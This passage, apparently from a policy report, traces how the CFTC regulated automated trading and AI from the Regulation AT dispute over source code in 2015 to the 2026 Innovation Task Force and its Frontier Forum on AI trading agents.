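Giancarlo, then a commissioner, had serious doubts about the proposed rule. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2015), he called some of the requirements "window dressing" because the industry already followed them. He noted that the CFTC had cited only three disruptive events in the United States in five and a half years, two of them in stock markets. He also feared that the rule would apply to a rural grain elevator company that automated its trades with a spreadsheet. The commission still unanimously approved the proposal for comment.

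In November 2016 the CFTC issued a revised version of its proposed Regulation AT, which dropped one of the three layers of controls. Traders with direct access would have to register only if they averaged at least 20,000 trades a day over six months, according to Bowen's (2016) *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Sharon Y. Bowen on Supplemental Notice*. Staff would need a commission vote before asking for source code.

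This did not satisfy Giancarlo, who voted against it. The dispute was about whether source code is like other trading records. In *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal*, Massad (2016) compared it to the records that human traders had always kept and regulators had always been able to inspect, and said nobody should be able to "hide behind their machines". Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, had argued that regulators could not find the real causes of trading events without source code. The trade associations FIA, SIFMA and ISDA opposed the plan, and ISDA called source code a firm's "lifeblood", according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2016). Giancarlo had added that source code differs from ordinary records of what a trader has done because it reveals what the trader will do next.

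Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, made the stronger argument. The new process would be no faster than a subpoena, since both needed a commission vote. It would mainly take away the owner's chance to challenge the demand. Investigators would also find out less from source code when a model learns, because the code describes how the model learns, while its strategy is in the numbers it adjusts as it does so. They might find out more by running the model on recorded market data.

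Giancarlo was less convincing about third-party software. Under the revised proposal, a firm using a third party's trading system could comply by obtaining a certification from the supplier and checking its accuracy, as WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016) explains. The firm would need a new certification after every material change. Giancarlo called this infeasible, partly because firms might lack the expertise to check a supplier's system. He may well have been right, but his objection is hard to reconcile with the principle in the primer from LabCFTC, the office he later founded, because a firm that cannot evaluate a model is in a poor position to direct it. The certification rule would have been awkward for a model that changes every day, but it would at least have made the advisor ask the vendor how the model learned before letting it trade.

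### What replaced it

In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3 to 2 to withdraw Regulation AT. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also ruled out both registering new classes of trader and demanding source code without a subpoena. Chairman Tarbert argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would have fixed those controls as they stood that year, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did.

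The commission adopted a much shorter rule that December by 4 votes to 1, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020) requires exchanges to have rules for traders that aim to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through risk controls, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC judges whether an exchange's measures are reasonable.

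Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the new rule. He complained that the proposed principles were only three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges, yet gave the CFTC a "blank check" to reinterpret them later. His best example came from September and October 2019, shortly before LabCFTC asked what happens when many AI systems interact. The volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, which track dollar interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties for excessive messages and began to disconnect repeat offenders. Behnam thought mandatory message limits could have prevented the episode. Tarbert could equally have used it to argue that exchanges fix such problems themselves, although this exchange acted only after the surge.

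Dan Berkovitz, who had opposed the withdrawal, voted for the new rule. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) called it an "incremental step" that affected traders only indirectly. The rule would do little about the rented model. An exchange's message limits might stop a program that floods the market with orders, but a model can spoof without sending an unusual number. Because the CFTC had decided against registering more traders, a firm trading its own money could still rent the model without taking on a duty to supervise under Regulation 166.3.

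## From LabCFTC to the Innovation Task Force, 2020 to 2026

While the commissioners argued over Regulation AT in 2020, LabCFTC looked for technology the agency itself could use. It postponed its New York office hours early that year and began a series of online events called Empower Innovation in September, according to the CFTC. It also finally held the agency's first prize competition.

### Project Streetlamp

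The CFTC's Registration Deficient List, or RED List, warns the public about foreign firms that appear to be taking American customers' money without registering. These firms may offer, for example, foreign exchange trading or binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. In April 2020 the CFTC (2020) invited inventors to automate the search for these firms with AI or other technology.

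The winner was Nakamoto Terminal (NTerminal), a data platform developer in Washington. Its tool gathered data on firms, applied the CFTC's criteria and drew up a list of candidates. The CFTC (2020) announced the result in November and said the tool could separate firms that belonged on the list from those that did not, but it gave no error rate. A legitimate firm listed by mistake would probably lose customers.

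Even so, Streetlamp was a sensible first project. A firm's registration status is a matter of record, unlike a trader's intent to cancel an order, and staff could check the tool's suggestions before publishing them.

The winner was not new to the CFTC, which already used NTerminal for market surveillance, investigations and litigation. But the contest let the agency describe a problem and see what inventors proposed, which Gorfine had said the procurement rules made difficult.

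### The Office of Technology Innovation

In July 2022 Rostin Behnam, by then the CFTC's chairman, turned LabCFTC into the Office of Technology Innovation (OTI). He said digital assets had "outgrown their sandboxes", though LabCFTC never had the power to run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms try out products under supervision and relaxed rules.

According to the CFTC's *Chairman Behnam Announces Technology and Customer Outreach Reorganization* (2022), Behnam also said that LabCFTC had "fulfilled its mission as set forth by former Chairman Giancarlo", but he did not say how he had measured this.

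OTI's main job was to support the CFTC's operating divisions, which supervise exchanges, clearing houses and other firms, and to help the agency work with other regulators at home and abroad. It still supported outreach, but its focus had shifted from outside innovators to the agency's own staff. Employees from elsewhere in the CFTC could spend time at OTI to learn about the technology. The permanent team consisted of a director, a policy and technology specialist, and someone in charge of communications and education. OTI reported directly to the chairman's office, much as LabCFTC had reported to the chairman since 2019.

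The new director, Jorge Herrada, was a former software engineer who had advised LabCFTC on technology for four years and then spent a year at the Federal Reserve, where he worked on experiments with a digital dollar. Jason Somensatto, a former acting director of LabCFTC, stayed in OTI and also joined Behnam's office to advise on digital assets.

The reasons for the reorganisation were fintech, digital assets and the growing number of ordinary people trading. AI was not among them, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until four months later.

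### Asking about AI again in 2024

On 25 January 2024, CFTC staff published a request for comment on AI in the agency's markets. They asked how to define AI, where firms used it or might use it, and what risks it posed, including manipulation, poor data, bias and decisions that nobody could explain. The primer had covered most of these subjects, but it listed uses of AI without any figures on adoption. Staff now asked firms to describe their own use, though responses were voluntary.

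That April, Commissioner Kristin Johnson called the request "an excellent beginning" and warned her colleagues not to "rest on our laurels". She said a subcommittee of the Market Risk Advisory Committee, which she sponsored, would develop its own AI projects. The projects were partly meant to help the CFTC comply with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

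Another group of outside advisers, the Technology Advisory Committee, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets* in May 2024. It recommended that the CFTC hold a public roundtable, consider a risk management framework in line with guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, coordinate with other agencies and build its own expertise. It also urged the CFTC to list the existing rules that apply to AI and look for gaps.

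The inventory was probably the most useful of these ideas. LabCFTC had asked who is responsible for AI without working through which existing rules already covered this, and an inventory would have shown the gaps in those rules. A framework could also have turned the primer's loose advice to developers into steps that a firm could show it had followed. However, the committee could only advise the commission, which was free to ignore it.

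On 5 December 2024 CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding registrants to follow existing rules when they use AI, whether they run it themselves or rely on a third-party provider. It gave examples of where those rules might apply, such as an exchange's market surveillance, a clearing house's settlement of trades and a broker's handling of customers' money. The advisory added no new duties.

This essentially repeated the primer's registrant principle and added rule numbers, which is an improvement because compliance officers can look them up. But in the rented-model case, the vendor and any unregistered customers would be no more accountable than before.

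### A smaller agency and a new task force

In the summer of 2025 the CFTC began firing staff. Prentice, reporting for Reuters, expected the firings to affect more than two dozen people, including some in the enforcement, market oversight and data divisions. The agency had 636 full-time equivalent positions that fiscal year. By February 2026 it had 535 employees, about 24 percent fewer than when Trump returned to office and its smallest workforce in 15 years, according to Blockport's *CFTC Staffing Falls 24% as Insider Risks Rise*.

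In spring 2025 the CFTC's website still had a page for its Office of Technology Innovation (OTI), which it called a "financial technology innovation hub". By March 2026 the agency's home page promoted "Innovation at the CFTC" instead, under "Latest News". The CFTC does not appear to have announced OTI's end, so it is unclear whether the agency abolished the office, merged it into another or stopped using the name.

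On 24 March 2026 the commission's new chairman, Michael Selig, launched the Innovation Task Force to help develop "a clear regulatory framework" for crypto assets, AI and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events such as elections (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Chairman Selig Announces Formation Of New Innovation Task Force*, 2026). Unlike LabCFTC, which mostly explained existing rules, the task force is directly involved in making new ones.

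Michael Passalacqua, a senior adviser to Selig, leads the task force. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Announces Innovation Task Force Staff* (2026) lists five initial members, all with law degrees. Two came from elsewhere in the CFTC. The other three had worked on crypto or blockchain matters at law firms or a consultancy, and none of the five biographies mentions AI. Lawyers are a reasonable choice for writing rules, but the group will need technical help if it wants to decide, for example, how a firm should test a model that keeps learning.

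Like LabCFTC, the task force meets with companies, which can request a meeting through an online form, although the CFTC warns that it may not be able to schedule every one. By May these meetings had given Selig some idea of what was coming. He expected a wave of products that would let people develop trading strategies and get financial advice by chatting with a model, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. Corso (2026), in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, reported Selig saying that the agency might write rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated firms.

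A chat interface of this kind raises the question of whether the company offering it must register. A person who is paid to advise others on futures trading generally has to register unless an exemption applies. If a company's model gives the same advice to a million customers, it is hard to see why the company should be exempt merely because no employee wrote the messages. The question is harder for a company whose general-purpose model answers a question about wheat futures among many unrelated requests.

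### AI as a substitute for staff

Selig also wanted the agency itself to use AI. He told the House Agriculture Committee on 16 April 2026 that he had been in office for just over a hundred days and had promised to modernise the agency (*Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig*, 2026). At the same hearing, he said the agency had lost about 20 percent of its staff and that AI and automation were helping to make up for the loss, according to *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves* (2026).

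The examples were modest. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported that staff used AI to review public comments on prediction market rules and Microsoft Copilot to draft memos, reports and presentations. The agency also had new software for processing companies' applications. Representative Nikki Budzinski doubted that this was enough to maintain the oversight taxpayers expect, and worried that "efficiency" could mean mass layoffs.

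She had a point, because drafting memos faster saves time but does not replace an investigator who knows how a particular market works. Selig promised the same committee that the CFTC would pursue fraud and insider trading aggressively as prediction markets grew, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). Yet he requested funding for 108 enforcement workers, fewer than the 140 the agency had in 2025.

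In October Selig went further and said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). LabCFTC had sketched this use in its primer seven years earlier. AI could let a small staff watch far more trading than they could by hand, but a person still has to look into every alarm that deserves attention. The hypothetical spoofing detector described earlier raised 10,098 alarms, of which 99 were real. That is about 72 alarms per person for an enforcement staff of 140, and about 94 for a staff of 108. A more accurate detector would reduce this work, so the error rates of the CFTC's AI will matter more as its staff shrinks.

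### The Innovation Advisory Committee

The task force works with the Innovation Advisory Committee, which first met on 20 August 2026. Walt Lukken, the head of FIA, chaired the committee, which brought together people from crypto, traditional finance and technology companies, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

Much of the AI discussion was about compute, the processing power that AI companies need. The CFTC had asked for comments on compute derivatives the day before. Lothian (2026), in *CFTC's New AI Playbook*, reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, and Raghu Yarlagadda, head of the crypto company FalconX, urged the agency to move quickly. A data center owner could use these derivatives to hedge against a fall in the price of computing power, much as a farmer uses wheat futures. Overseeing such contracts is familiar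 work for a derivatives regulator and has little to do with the questions in the primer.

On those questions, the speakers wanted the CFTC to regulate conduct rather than technology. Tom Sexton, head of the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, argued that the agency should care only about identification and attribution, whether an order comes from an Excel macro or an advanced AI model. Another participant wanted every order to remain traceable to a responsible person or entity, and cited the fight over source code in Regulation AT as a warning, according to Cooley.

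LabCFTC had taken much the same position in 2019. But attribution only establishes who sent an order. In the rented-model case, investigators would know the sender from the start and might still be unable to show intent. If the CFTC wants the same orders to have the same legal result whether a person or a model sends them, it will have to say more about the duties firms have to the market when they deploy a model.

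Participants also suggested formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. It could work well for a smart contract that must never pay out twice, but it is a poor fit for spoofing because someone would first have to write a specification that distinguishes spoofing from honest cancellation.

On security, Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase argued that the most advanced models favour defenders, who can scan their own code for flaws before deploying it. Wilson wanted AI companies to release new models as soon as possible for similar reasons. Their argument depends on how quickly defenders act, since an attacker with the same model can search any public code. Mike Belshe, head of the crypto custody company BitGo, warned against "regulatory honeypots", stores of sensitive data that regulators demand and hackers then target. This would also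 have been a good objection to a government repository of trading code. Lothian, who thought the industry often objected to data collection by reflex, found Belshe's objection sensible.

### The forum of October 2026

On 21 September 2026 the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables called the Frontier Forums. The first, planned for 28 October, would cover "artificial intelligence and agentic finance". Agentic finance means financial activity by AI agents that decide and transact for a user.

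The agenda released on 20 October renamed the subject "Super Intelligence", or SI (*CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to use the term for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new name is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, while the government's term could also cover a program that sorts customer complaints.

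The agenda had two sessions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). The first was about how the technology might change trading, price discovery, risk management and oversight. The second was about agents that carry out transactions and the CFTC requirements that might apply to them. The speakers came mainly from companies and industry groups, and the agenda contained no regulatory decision.

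EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reported that Selig illustrated the problem with a refrigerator that earns money by staking Ether and spends it on groceries. Staking means locking up crypto tokens to help run a blockchain in return for a reward. The example is odd for a derivatives regulator, because the refrigerator could do all this without trading derivatives. But someone could easily give it a futures account to protect the family against rising food prices, and Selig's questions would then clearly fall within the CFTC's work.

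They overlap with the primer's, but only in part:

| Subject | LabCFTC in 2019 | Selig in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Might AI need some form of licensing or certification? | Does an agent's developer have to register? |
| Responsibility | The registrant is responsible, but are the vendor and developer responsible too? | Who is accountable for what an agent does? |
| Identity | No separate question | How can regulators identify the customer behind an agent's trades? |

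The identity question is the newest. Selig said the current framework assumes regulators can identify each market participant and the role it plays. The primer's registrant principle rests on the same assumption. The refrigerator would have no obvious registrant. The family might not know the appliance trades, the manufacturer might have bought the agent from another company, and the agent might hold the assets itself.

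Registering the developer would give the CFTC someone to supervise who probably understands the agent. Registration would make sense for a company that sells an agent specifically to trade futures, but less so for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know that someone else has connected it to a trading account. A registered broker that opens the account could check whose money it is, but this would not settle who is responsible for the agent's decisions.

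Selig said agents could give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that only large institutions can afford now. He also said they might make unexpected choices when markets shift, and their speed could make surveillance harder. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for feedback, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

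He also warned that agents built on similar models might trade in the same direction at the same time. LabCFTC had asked in 2019 how a growing number of AI systems would interact. The question has become more pressing as general-purpose models have spread, because thousands of agents with different owners can now share one model. Identifying those owners would not solve this problem, because if 10,000 agents all sold wheat futures in the same minute, the CFTC might know every customer's name and find that none had done anything wrong.
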